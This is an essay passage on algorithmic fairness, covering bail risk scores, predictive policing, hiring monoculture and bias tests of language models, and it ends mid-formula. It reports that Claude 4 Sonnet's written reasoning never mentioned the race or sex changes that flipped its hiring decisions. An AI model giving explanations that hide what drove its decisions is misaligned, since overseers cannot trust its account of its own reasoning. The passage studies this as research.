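In 2016 Sorelle Friedler and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to two assumptions about data. The first, which they call "what you see is what you get", is that the records give a roughly accurate picture of people's abilities or risks. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups don't differ in the trait that matters, so a gap in the records must come from how society has treated or measured people.

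Suppose the average score on a university entrance test is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and the last place will go to either an applicant from group A with 62 or one from group B with 55. If the scores are accurate, the applicant from group A is better. If the groups are equal on average and the test understates group B's scores by 10 points, the applicant from group B should have scored 65 and should get the place. Individual fairness makes sense under the first assumption, because people with similar records are then similar, while demographic parity makes sense under the second. The scores are the same either way, so the university can't use them to decide which assumption to make.

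Hedden builds the first assumption into the example by stipulating that the labels on the coins are true. The Broward County records covered only arrests, and Long concedes that COMPAS, though calibrated for arrests, may be miscalibrated for reoffending.

Outside evidence can sometimes help, but it doesn't always show that the groups are equal. In the hospital study, the Black patients were sicker on average. A hospital that assumed equal health and offered places to the same share of each group would therefore have turned away Black patients who were sicker than some of the white patients it accepted.

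## When does a disparity or an error become a social harm?

An error rate doesn't measure how mistakes affect people. In 2018 a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail of $7,500 for a man arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges. He couldn't pay, so he spent 83 days in jail waiting for his trial. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, uses the case to explain the stakes of a bail decision. Even a few days in jail can lead to someone losing a job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. A false positive, in which a risk tool labels a harmless defendant dangerous, can have roughly these consequences.

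In another programme, the same mistake could benefit the person being scored. Suppose a city uses a tool to score homeless people by need and offers flats to those with the highest scores. Someone whose need the tool overestimates gets a flat, and the next person on the list, whom the tool may have scored correctly, goes without.

In slides for *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright contrasts using scores to allocate flats with using them to inform judges' decisions. The number of flats is fixed, so the scores affect only who gets one. Judges have no fixed number of people to release, so risk scores can change how many people go to jail as well as which people.

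### Kinds of harm

Losing a flat or one's freedom is an *allocative harm*, which occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources from people. A *representational harm* occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group, even if nobody loses a job or a loan. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew this distinction, and machine learning researchers have used it widely since 2017.

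Demeaning people can also lead to material harm. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that searches for first names associated with Black people brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names associated with white people. The advertisements demean people whether or not anyone acts on them. If an employer looks up an applicant, sees such an advertisement and hires somebody else because of it, the applicant also misses out on a job.

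Accurate results can cause representational harm by reinforcing a stereotype, as with the image search for "CEO". A test of accuracy won't detect this harm, so researchers often have to ask the people affected, and their answers are harder to total than lost jobs.

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 172 papers and frameworks and sorted the harms they described into five kinds.

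| Kind of harm | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly pictures of Black women |
| Allocative | People lose opportunities or money | Advertisers show housing adverts to some races and not others |
| Quality of service | A product works worse for some groups | Speech recognition misunderstands Black speakers more often |
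| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or their privacy, health or control over their lives | A man uses an app to control his former girlfriend's car |
| Societal | Damage builds up across institutions, culture or the environment | Automated accounts spread political propaganda |

The quality-of-service category covers losses that are easy to dismiss one at a time. In one study that Shelby and colleagues cite, speech recognition got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Correcting these errors takes work. Some people avoid the corrections by changing how they talk, which is also work, and one of them complained of having to change "who I am, just to talk to technology".

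Many of the harms in the table have nothing to do with bias. The woman whose former boyfriend could control her car would have been no safer if the app had worked equally well for every race and sex. The review also lists harms that researchers have described, but doesn't show how common or serious each one is. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the literature mostly reflects Western academic views and leaves out much of what community groups have reported.

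### Systems that fail everyone

Michigan used an algorithm called MIDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. It falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One accused man, a father of two young children, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. We can recognize this as a harm without comparing error rates between groups.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) open *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* with this case. They argue that people who worry about the ethics of AI too often assume that it works. Audits of hiring tools, for example, usually check the four-fifths rule but rarely mention whether the tool predicts job performance. A tool that picked applicants at random would pass such an audit if enough people applied.

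The paper's best example may be a face recognition pilot at New York's transport authority, which had a reported error rate of 100%. A system that gets everyone wrong has no disparity in its error rates at all. (The authority carried on with the programme.)

Raji and colleagues started with a public database of more than 800 AI controversies and picked out 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. They sorted the failures into four types:

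- *Impossible tasks*, such as judging from a face whether someone is a criminal. Researchers at Harrisburg University announced a program for this in 2020 and said it had "no racial bias".
- *Engineering failures*, which include bad designs, faulty code and missing safety features.
- *Failures after deployment*, when a system meets conditions or attacks that its makers didn't prepare for.
- *Communication failures*, when a vendor exaggerates what a product can do.

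The Harrisburg program shows why the order of the questions matters. If faces carry no information about criminality, people would still be accused at random even after racial bias was removed from the predictions.

Raji and colleagues think that showing a product doesn't work should end the argument, because there are then no benefits to weigh against the harms. This is convincing for the face recognition pilot, but most disputed tools work to some extent. COMPAS did only a little better than guessing, and a court still has to decide whether that is good enough to influence who goes to jail. Raji and colleagues concede that functionality is difficult to define. A product can meet its vendor's specification and still not solve the customer's problem, but if a product has to meet everyone's expectations to count as working, nearly every ethical complaint becomes a complaint that it doesn't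 work.

Because the researchers selected cases of failure, their collection can't show what share of AI systems fail. The cases also predate today's language models, which can do much that the systems of 2021 couldn't. The categories have lasted better, and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces them in its discussion of general-purpose AI. It is harder to tell whether a general-purpose product works because it has no single task to test.

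A system can also cause harm when it is accurate and has no disparity between groups. Suppose a government uses software to match photos of a demonstration with correctly labelled passport pictures, and the software identifies 99% of the people in every racial group. The people identified may still lose their jobs, or stay at home next time. An audit of error rates would not detect this harm, because it comes from being identified.

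### Judges who overrule the score

In many programmes, a person decides what to do with the algorithm's output and can add or remove a disparity. The most detailed evidence comes from Kentucky, the example in the Data Smart Schools post on Raji's thread.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee filled in a checklist and added up the points. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The employee then phoned a judge, who heard the risk level but not the exact score and decided within minutes whether the defendant would have to post money to leave jail.

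In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges who disagreed only had to give a brief reason. About 90% of defendants fell into those two categories, but just before the law, judges had released only 32% of those defendants without money bail.

The scoring stayed the same, but the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright (2024) estimates that judges had already consulted it in about 81% of cases, so most of the change in their decisions probably came from the recommendation. The estimates that follow may still overstate its effect somewhat. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so they serve as a comparison group for changes that affected all defendants alike:

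$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{low, moderate}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{high}}$$

If release without money bail had risen by 18 percentage points for the first group and 3 points for the second, the estimated effect would be 15 points. That is about what Albright found for all defendants together. The results differed by race:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
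|---|---|---|
| Cases | 119,427 | 22,662 |
| No money bail, before the law | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Estimated effect of the recommendation | +17.5 points | +9.4 points |
| No money bail, after the law | 46.0% | 36.7% |
| No money bail, if judges had always followed the recommendation | 94.8% | 91.5% |

Black defendants had somewhat higher scores, so the recommendations alone would have produced a gap of 3.3 points, but the actual gap was 9.3 points. A gap also appeared between Black and white defendants with identical scores, when those scores were low enough to bring a recommendation. An audit of the checklist would have missed most of this disparity.

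Most of the gap in Albright's data came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges trusting the recommendation for white defendants and ignoring it for Black ones. Megan Stevenson, who had studied the same law earlier, did describe something like the second pattern to The Intercept (2020), saying that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk when the defendant was white and higher risk when the defendant was Black.

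As with the arrest rates in Tennessee, a statewide gap can appear even if each judge treats both groups alike. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a handful more than 30% were. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When Albright accounted for differences between judges, the racial difference in the effect shrank by 75%, to about 2 points, and that remaining difference could be due to chance.

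The evidence on individual judges is not entirely consistent. An earlier analysis, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019), used 383,080 bail decisions about male defendants. Differences between judges explained most of the racial gap for low-risk defendants, but a gap remained for moderate-risk defendants even among those who came before the same judge in the same month. The 2024 analysis combined the two risk levels, which might hide a difference in one of them. In a 2025 revision, Albright drops the racial comparison from the abstract and concentrates on why recommendations affect judges at all. Albright suggests that judges who follow official advice get less of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

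Whether the recommendation harmed Black defendants depends on what their outcomes are compared with. They were more likely to avoid money bail with the recommendation than without it, so on average it helped them. But it helped white defendants nearly twice as much, and the gap between the two groups grew from 1.4 points to 9.3. If a policy harms people only when it leaves them worse off than before, this is a disparity but not a harm. But Black defendants did lose part of what the law had promised them if defendants with the same score are owed the same chance of release.

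Avoiding money bail is also not the same as avoiding jail. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only four points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Part of the reason is probably that some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have found the money and been released anyway. Measuring the harm properly would require comparing days in jail, lost jobs and guilty pleas by race.

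Kosuke Imai and colleagues got a less worrying result from a randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the court supplied a risk assessment in randomly chosen cases and withheld it in the rest. They found that the assessment had little effect on decisions overall or on racial differences in them, though it seemed to widen an existing gap between men and women. Random assignment is a stronger design than comparing decisions before and after a new law. But the experiment tested a different tool in a single county, and much of Kentucky's gap arose because counties responded differently, which an experiment in one county can't detect.

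### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Decisions can also produce the data used in later decisions, so an early imbalance can last or grow. The standard example of this *feedback loop* is predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to suggest where officers should patrol.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same number of drug offences, and officers find offences in proportion to the number of patrols. The police begin with 60 patrols in neighbourhood A and 40 in B, and record 60 offences in A and 40 in B. If the software divides the next year's patrols in proportion to recorded offences, it will send 60 to A and 40 to B again. The imbalance continues every year, and each year's records appear to justify it.

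In general, if $P$ is the number of patrols in a neighbourhood and $c$ is its true rate of offending, next year's patrols will be in the ratio

$$\frac{P_A^{\text{next}}}{P_B^{\text{next}}} = \frac{P_A}{P_B} \times \frac{c_A}{c_B}$$

When the true rates are equal, the last factor is 1 and the ratio doesn't change. When offences are 10% more common in A, the ratio grows by 10% every year because the software counts the same difference in crime again each year. If the police start with 50 patrols in each neighbourhood, A will have about 92 of the 100 after 25 years, although only 52% of the offences happen there.

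A cruder rule makes the disparity worse. If the police move ten patrols each year to whichever neighbourhood recorded more crime, the split goes from 60 and 40 to 70 and 30, then 80 and 20, even when the neighbourhoods are identical.

Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved a version of this result in 2018. They represented the police records as an urn of balls, with a different colour for each neighbourhood. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they find a crime. If one neighbourhood has slightly more crime, almost all the balls are eventually its colour. Their remedy is to give less weight to crimes found where the police were already likely to patrol. In the example, dividing the 60 and 40 recorded offences by the 60 and 40 patrols gives the same rate in both neighbourhoods.

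In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested a published policing algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, it assigned an increasingly high probability to crime in the places it had already chosen.

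Both results depend on the police finding the crimes themselves. Burglary victims call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose residents of each neighbourhood report 100 offences a year, in addition to the 60 and 40 that patrols find. The police then record 160 and 140 offences, so A's share of the patrols falls from 60% to 53%, and a year later to 51%. Reports from the public weaken the loop, and in this example they eventually remove the imbalance. They help less if one neighbourhood trusts the police less and reports fewer crimes, or if the true crime rates differ.

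There is little field evidence. In Los Angeles, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues ran a trial in which officers followed either an algorithm's map or a human analyst's map on randomly chosen days. They reported in 2018 that the racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Two of the researchers had co-founded the company that sold the algorithm. A more basic limitation is that the analysts may have relied on the same skewed records. The trial also covered burglary and vehicle crime, which victims usually report, and comparing one day with another can't reveal an imbalance that takes years to build up. The trial is therefore evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts at choosing places for those crimes. The runaway loop remains a sound prediction about drug policing under certain assumptions, but nobody has measured how often real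 police forces meet those assumptions.

### Turned down everywhere

When many employers buy screening software from one vendor, a person's rejections by those employers may be linked. Researchers call this an *algorithmic monoculture*. Bommasani and colleagues used the pymetrics records to follow the same applicants from one employer to another. The records also showed adverse impact in some positions.

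Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by all four, meaning that none recommended them. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected by all ten. If every decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people would have been rejected by all four positions and one in 6,000 by all ten. The researchers also calculated chance more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate. Rejection by every position was still more common than chance predicts, however many applications people had made.

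The 4% is the figure that people quote, but only 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions, so it represents about 20 people. The figure for four positions represents about 3,600. (84% of applicants applied to only one.)

One reason for the pattern is that employers shared models or data. Some used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to be rejected by the other, but few people in the data applied to two such employers. More often the models differed but used the same record of how the applicant had played the games, and models that select for similar habits of play tend to reject the same people.

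For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 applications with invented résumés to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every employer ignored was close to what chance predicts. At ten applications it was 3.2%, nearly the same as the 4% at pymetrics, but these employers called back only about a quarter of applicants, so chance alone would have produced 6.4%. The pymetrics data differ in how far the 4% exceeds what chance predicts.

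The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The experimenters had designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about which were weak. Real applicants vary in quality, and if some would do badly in most jobs, ten employers with ten unrelated tests would also reject the same people more often than chance predicts. The researchers say they have no measure of how good the applicants were, and without one nobody can tell how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor.

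The researchers tested whether the rejected applicants would have been rejected by all of the vendor's models. They had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with its other models, and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Each person was recommended by at least 52 models. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated people applying to positions connected to their own through shared applicants. It took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

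Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that none of this shows that a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, 10 will go without, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Rejection by one employer also doesn't guarantee rejection by the next. If all employers rank people in the same order, the person ranked second at the first company is ranked first among those still available to the second, because the top-ranked person has already taken a job.

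They also doubt that sharing an algorithm makes a whole racial group more likely to be shut out. One algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 algorithms are to share the same bias. But with separate algorithms, people can lose out without being at the bottom of any list. If each employer has a different favourite, for example, someone they all rank second may get no job. Which arrangement is riskier for a group depends on how the algorithms are biased, though a single biased algorithm is at least easier to find and correct.

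Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously the objection that a shared algorithm loses information. If it underrates a talented applicant, every employer makes the same mistake, whereas with separate algorithms some employer may notice the talent. In a model that Raghavan published with Jon Kleinberg in 2021, each of two companies does better by switching to a more accurate shared algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet once both have switched, the people they hire can be worse on average. Combining many algorithms into one could recover the lost information, but it is unclear whether competing companies would manage to do that.

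The point about 90 jobs is correct, and it rebuts the claim that shared algorithms cause unemployment as such, but it doesn't settle who bears the unemployment. Ten people out of work for a year each are probably worse off than 120 people out of work for a month each, because long unemployment uses up savings, damages health and makes employers warier. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm would change its ranking as people gained experience and qualifications. The pymetrics system, however, stored each applicant's results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days, so someone who played the games badly on New Year's Day would apply to every pymetrics employer with the same results until late November.

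## What does bias mean in a language model?

Each pymetrics model did one task, scoring gameplay for a single position. *Large language models*, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, do many, including sorting résumés, writing computer code, summarising medical records and making up bedtime stories. Developers train them on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions.

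To calculate a false positive rate, an auditor needs a yes-or-no output and a record of what really happened, and a children's story provides neither. *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, 2026) reports that female characters almost vanished when leading models wrote children's stories about animals. No single story is wrong for having a male character, so someone has to choose what to compare the stories with before calling them biased. A model that exactly copied the mix in a male-dominated library of children's books would be biased if the standard is that half the animals should be female, but not if the standard is the books themselves.

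When a language model screens résumés, each decision is a yes or a no, so an impact ratio can be calculated. But the employer writes the *prompt*, the instructions that go to the model with each résumé, and a different prompt can produce different decisions about the same people. An impact ratio therefore describes one model with one prompt, and there is no single ratio for ChatGPT as a whole.

### A word without a definition

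Researchers in this field used "bias" loosely before chatbots became popular. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in software that processes written language. They found that many never explained which behaviour was harmful, how, or to whom.

The papers used "racial bias", for instance, for at least three different findings. Some studied *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent words and place similarly used words close together, and found African American names closer to unpleasant words than European American names. Others found that software for rating emotion scored a sentence differently when the name in it changed. A third group found that filters for offensive language gave worse ratings to tweets with features of African-American English. The first two findings concern text about Black people, while the third concerns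 text written by them, and the likely harm is that their harmless posts are removed.

Blodgett and colleagues then compared the harm cited as each paper's motivation with the harm its method addressed. A paper could count in more than one row.

| | Papers with this motive | Papers whose method addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative harm, such as lost jobs or credit | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
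| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations between language and output | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or missing | 23 | 0 |

Researchers studying stereotypes in embeddings typically argued that embeddings associate women with the home, that an employer might use them to filter résumés, and that women might then lose jobs, but they measured only the association. Blodgett and colleagues reply that a demeaning stereotype is harmful in itself, so a paper about stereotypes doesn't need a hypothetical job loss to seem important. They ask researchers to state who is harmed and why, to read work from other disciplines on language and social hierarchy, and to learn from the communities that the software affects.

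One study in their survey shows why this advice is practical. When researchers told tweet labellers about differences between dialects, the labellers became significantly less likely to label tweets with features of African-American English as offensive. Some of the filters' bias had evidently come from labellers misreading the dialect. This is the same kind of measurement error as in the hospital's cost records.

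Five years later, Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers published over ten years at four leading venues. They found that 155 of them (82%) gave no working definition of bias beyond a technical one, and that 94 of the 155 had appeared in the previous five years, after the earlier survey. That count can't show whether the habit has become more or less common, because it doesn't come with the total number of recent papers. It does set a minimum. Only 34 papers in the whole review defined the word. Even if all 34 were recent, there would be 128 recent papers, and 73% of them would lack a definition. (The paper's introduction gives different figures, 74 out of 136, which would make the minimum 58%.)

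The two reviews also applied different tests, since a paper can define bias precisely without explaining who is harmed. Most papers in the newer review did not define bias, and far more of them studied gender (151 of 189) than race or ethnicity (57).

### Swapping the name

The most common way to test a language model for bias is to give it the same text twice, changing only a name or the pronouns. The test does not need a correct answer to compare the outputs with. If the outputs differ consistently, the change must be the cause, because everything else is the same. The idea comes from experiments in which economists sent employers invented résumés under different names. It is related to counterfactual fairness, but simpler.

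For a yes-or-no decision on $n$ résumés, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i^{A} - y_i^{B}\right)$$

where $y_i^{A}$ is 1 if the model recommends résumé $i$ under a name from group A and 0 if it doesn't, and $y_i^{B}$ is the same for group B.

The two sets of applicants have identical qualifications, so a gap can't come from different base rates or from who chose to apply. The pymetrics records couldn't rule out those explanations.

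The average gap can still hide how often changing the name changes the result. Suppose a model recommends 46 of 100 résumés under group A's names and 40 under group B's, a gap of 6 points. It could be that 6 résumés passed only with a group A name. It could also be that 20 passed only with a group A name and 14 only with a group B name, so the result changed with the name for 34 résumés. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because language models usually generate text partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers therefore need many pairs, and preferably several runs of each.

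### 617 care records

Text is harder to compare than yes-or-no answers. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested a realistic use, summarising notes by social workers at a London local authority about older people who need care. Rickman had Meta's Llama 3 rewrite each note with the person's gender swapped, discarded pairs that no longer matched sentence by sentence, and kept 617 pairs. Four models then summarised both versions of each note at six length limits.

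Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women. Summaries by Google's Gemma did:

| Use in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The odd-looking result in the last row reflects a difference in style. Gemma often began a woman's summary with "the text describes" before giving her needs, whereas a man's summary stated his needs directly. In one pair of summaries, based on notes that were identical apart from gender, the man had gone to hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Rickman checked whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for the men and found that it almost never did. Instead, it left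 out the women's illnesses or described them vaguely.

Rickman also used software that rates how positive or negative a text is, and it rated Gemma's summaries of men as more negative. The summaries were more negative at least partly because they mentioned illness more often, and a council that allocates care by need may give more of it to the person who sounds sicker, so the ratings alone don't establish a bias against men. The rating tools were also unreliable. Ratings from the two that Rickman kept were barely correlated (0.09). Rickman dropped a third because it rated the male and female versions of the original notes differently, so its own sensitivity to gender could have been mistaken for Gemma's.

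There are reasons to be cautious about the finding that Llama 3 showed no gender bias in this test. The same model had rewritten the notes beforehand, which may have made them unusually easy for it to treat alike, and counting words can miss differences in tone. Rickman also cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia material. A difference can also matter without being statistically significant. BART, an older model in the test, used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, which could easily be chance. But a care worker reads one summary at a time, and a single remark about a woman's unwise decisions could affect what that worker does next.

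### Gaps that point both ways

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether name-swap results still hold when the prompt is more like one an employer would use. They gave models résumés under names that signalled different races and sexes, and asked whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included some instruction not to discriminate. With the simplest prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

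The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) recommended Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same résumés. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. The gap in the commercial models disappeared when the researchers asked for written reasoning before the decision, but returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

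Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, but the gap remained about the same size. They don't have a firm explanation. Every prompt included a warning against discrimination, which may have made the models overcorrect. An employer couldn't ignore the gap just because it favours Black applicants and women, since Title VII also protects white men.

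UW News' *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) reports that three models ranking résumés in a University of Washington study favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never ranked Black men's names above white men's. But Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments with résumés and interview transcripts in which models rated women and people of colour above white men.

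These results don't contradict one another, because the studies used different models, and ranking a pile of résumés is a different task from accepting or rejecting each one. The 85% is also a measure of how often the models preferred a white-associated name, not how strongly. A model that put those names slightly ahead in 85 of 100 tests would get the same figure as one that put them far ahead. This evidence doesn't support a general claim that language models discriminate against Black applicants, or in favour of them. Any such claim has to be limited to a particular model, task and prompt, and probably a date, because developers replace these models every few months.

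Reading a model's explanations cannot replace the test. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when the applicant's race or sex changed, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

### From the model to the decision

Even the "realistic" prompts lacked a detailed job description, which almost any employer would supply, and the real résumés all came from information technology. If a company's name can produce a gap of several points, a job description might widen, close or reverse it. The safest test uses the exact prompt an employer intends to use and is repeated whenever the prompt or the model changes.

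Whether a gap in the output affects a decision also depends on the person who reads it. UW News' *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025) reported an experiment in which 528 people chose between male job candidates. Without advice, their choices showed little racial bias. When they received recommendations from a simulated model, they mirrored whatever bias the researchers had built into it. The experiment is good evidence that human review won't reliably remove a model's bias. It doesn't measure how often employers receive such biased advice, because the researchers invented the advice. People in other settings don't always follow recommendations. Kentucky's judges, for example, often ignored the recommendation to release a defendant.

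Rickman did not give the summaries to social workers to see whether the women would have received fewer hours of care. Rickman thinks an in-person assessment would correct some of the first impression, but that expecting it to correct everything would be optimistic. That seems right, but we can only guess at the size of the effect.

### Accents and dialects

A name is only one clue to who someone is. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, some models also favoured applicants whose résumés mentioned a historically Black college, even without a name. Writing style is another clue. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reported in November that language models can associate different English dialects with different stereotypes. A name-swap test would miss this because both versions of the text are in the same dialect.

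*Invisible Filters* (2025) examines how models score job interviews from different cultures, and separately tests the effect of swapping names within its Indian interviews. A model's scores could stay the same when names are swapped and still be lower for people who phrase their answers differently. Whether that is unfair depends on the job, since clear English matters more in a call centre than in a warehouse.

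Some models now take spoken questions directly, so researchers can vary the voice. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much the speaker's accent affected responses in five kinds of task, using recordings of people with different first languages. In one set of recordings, the average bias score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. A second set showed the same pattern and a similar ranking of the models. Hiring, the task that worries people most, had the smallest gap, so an audit of hiring alone would have understated these models' bias.

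*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the quality of models' replies to speakers with different accents. One model, LFM2-Audio, was most helpful to speakers with a southern British accent and least helpful to those with an eastern European accent, a difference of 0.59 points. The largest difference for another model, Qwen3-Omni, was 0.14 points. Most of the effects were small. The models were also uniformly polite, and 88% of the comparisons of respectfulness ended in a tie. Checking only for rudeness would have found almost nothing and missed that LFM2-Audio gave some speakers slightly less useful answers.

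### When the answers should differ

All of these tests treat a difference as a fault. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fair model sometimes has to treat groups differently. For example, the military draft in the United States applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives a man and a woman the same answer about whether it applies to them is wrong in one of the two cases.

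Suppose a name-swap test has 100 pairs of questions, and in 20 of them the two answers should differ. A model that ignores gender will give matching answers every time and get a perfect score, but it will mislead somebody in those 20 pairs. A model that handled all 100 pairs correctly would appear biased in 20 of them.

Rickman dealt with this by leaving notes that mention mastectomies or domestic violence out of the 617 records, because swapping the gender would no longer describe a comparable situation. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it also means the test can't detect when a summary plays down domestic violence, which might be among the most dangerous mistakes a model could make in social care.

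Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of questions, 16,000 in total, and tested ten models on them. They distinguish questions of fact, such as who is subject to the draft, from questions of value. In one of their value examples, calling a Muslim person a terrorist may be more harmful than calling a girl one, because it draws on a stereotype. They separate both kinds from tests of association, such as whether a model links nurses with women. They found that awareness of differences between groups is a separate dimension of fairness, and that existing methods of reducing bias may weaken that awareness.

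Unlike the factual questions, the value questions don't have answers that anyone can look up, and people who think an insult is equally bad whoever receives it will reject the answer key. A low score on the value questions may mean that the model is insensitive, or only that its answers reflect different values from the researchers'.

### Political slant

Many people who complain that a chatbot is biased mean that it leans left or right. This sense is closer to the word's origin. Ghosh and Wilson trace "bias" to an Old French word for a slant, which entered English through the game of bowls, where an unevenly weighted ball curves as it rolls. They argue that such a leaning isn't the same as harm, and that nobody can remove every opinion from a model that learned from human writing.

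The US government has used the word "bias" as an accusation. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires accurate answers and honesty about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as the main threat. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders.

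Unlike the other tests, the rule against deliberate judgements depends on what the developer intended, whereas a name-swap test uses only the model's output. A slant that a model picked up from its training text without anyone wanting it wouldn't break the rule, however strong it was. A deliberate slant could be acceptable if the developer disclosed it.

There are several ways to measure slant, and they can give different results. The oldest is to give a model a political questionnaire and place its answers on a scale from left to right. This is quick, but people seldom ask a chatbot to tick "agree" or "strongly agree", and a model that leans one way on a form may write balanced essays. A second method adapts the name swap. The tester requests essays for stricter and for looser gun laws, then compares their quality and how often the model refuses. If it refuses 2 of 50 requests from one side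 and 12 of 50 from the other, it is treating the two sides unequally, whatever one thinks about guns. A third method is to show the answers to people of different parties and ask which way the answers lean. This measures readers' perceptions, and readers who see a slant may be reacting to an unwelcome fact.

That last problem is the main reason neutrality is disputed. A model can describe each position on a question of values, such as how to weigh a woman's choice against the life of a fetus, in terms its supporters would accept. But giving both sides equal room on a question of fact can mislead. Human activity is warming the climate, and in the United States a model that states this plainly will sound closer to one party than the other. The order requires both accuracy and neutrality, which conflict in such cases unless neutrality means following the evidence. The political centre also differs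 between countries. Public health care for everyone is a mainstream position in Britain but a left-wing one in America, so an answer that is neutral in one country can be slanted in the other.

Developers can still reduce slant, for example by fixing lopsided refusals, without settling what the centre is. But correcting bias in one sense sometimes introduces bias in another. The order's objections include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". A developer who adjusted a model to put more female badgers in its stories would be correcting the disparity that worried the University of Washington researchers, but might have to explain the adjustment to a federal customer.

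## What can debiasing fix?

*Debiasing* means changing a model's data, training or decision thresholds to reduce some measure of disparity, as when a developer adjusts a model to put more female badgers in its stories. The developer has to choose the measure first, and a model can improve on that measure while getting worse on others.

### Three places to intervene

*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) sorts debiasing methods by when they act. *Pre-processing* changes the training data, *in-processing* builds fairness into the training, and *post-processing* adjusts the output of a finished model.

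Pre-processing can mean replacing a bad label, as with the hospital tool. If nobody has a better label, a developer can *reweight* the existing records so that some count for more than others. Suppose a city has records of 200 benefit claims, 100 from each of two groups. Investigators found errors in 60 of the claims from group A and 40 of those from group B. A common method gives each record the weight

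$$w = \frac{\text{share of records from the group} \times \text{share of records with the label}}{\text{share of records with both}}$$

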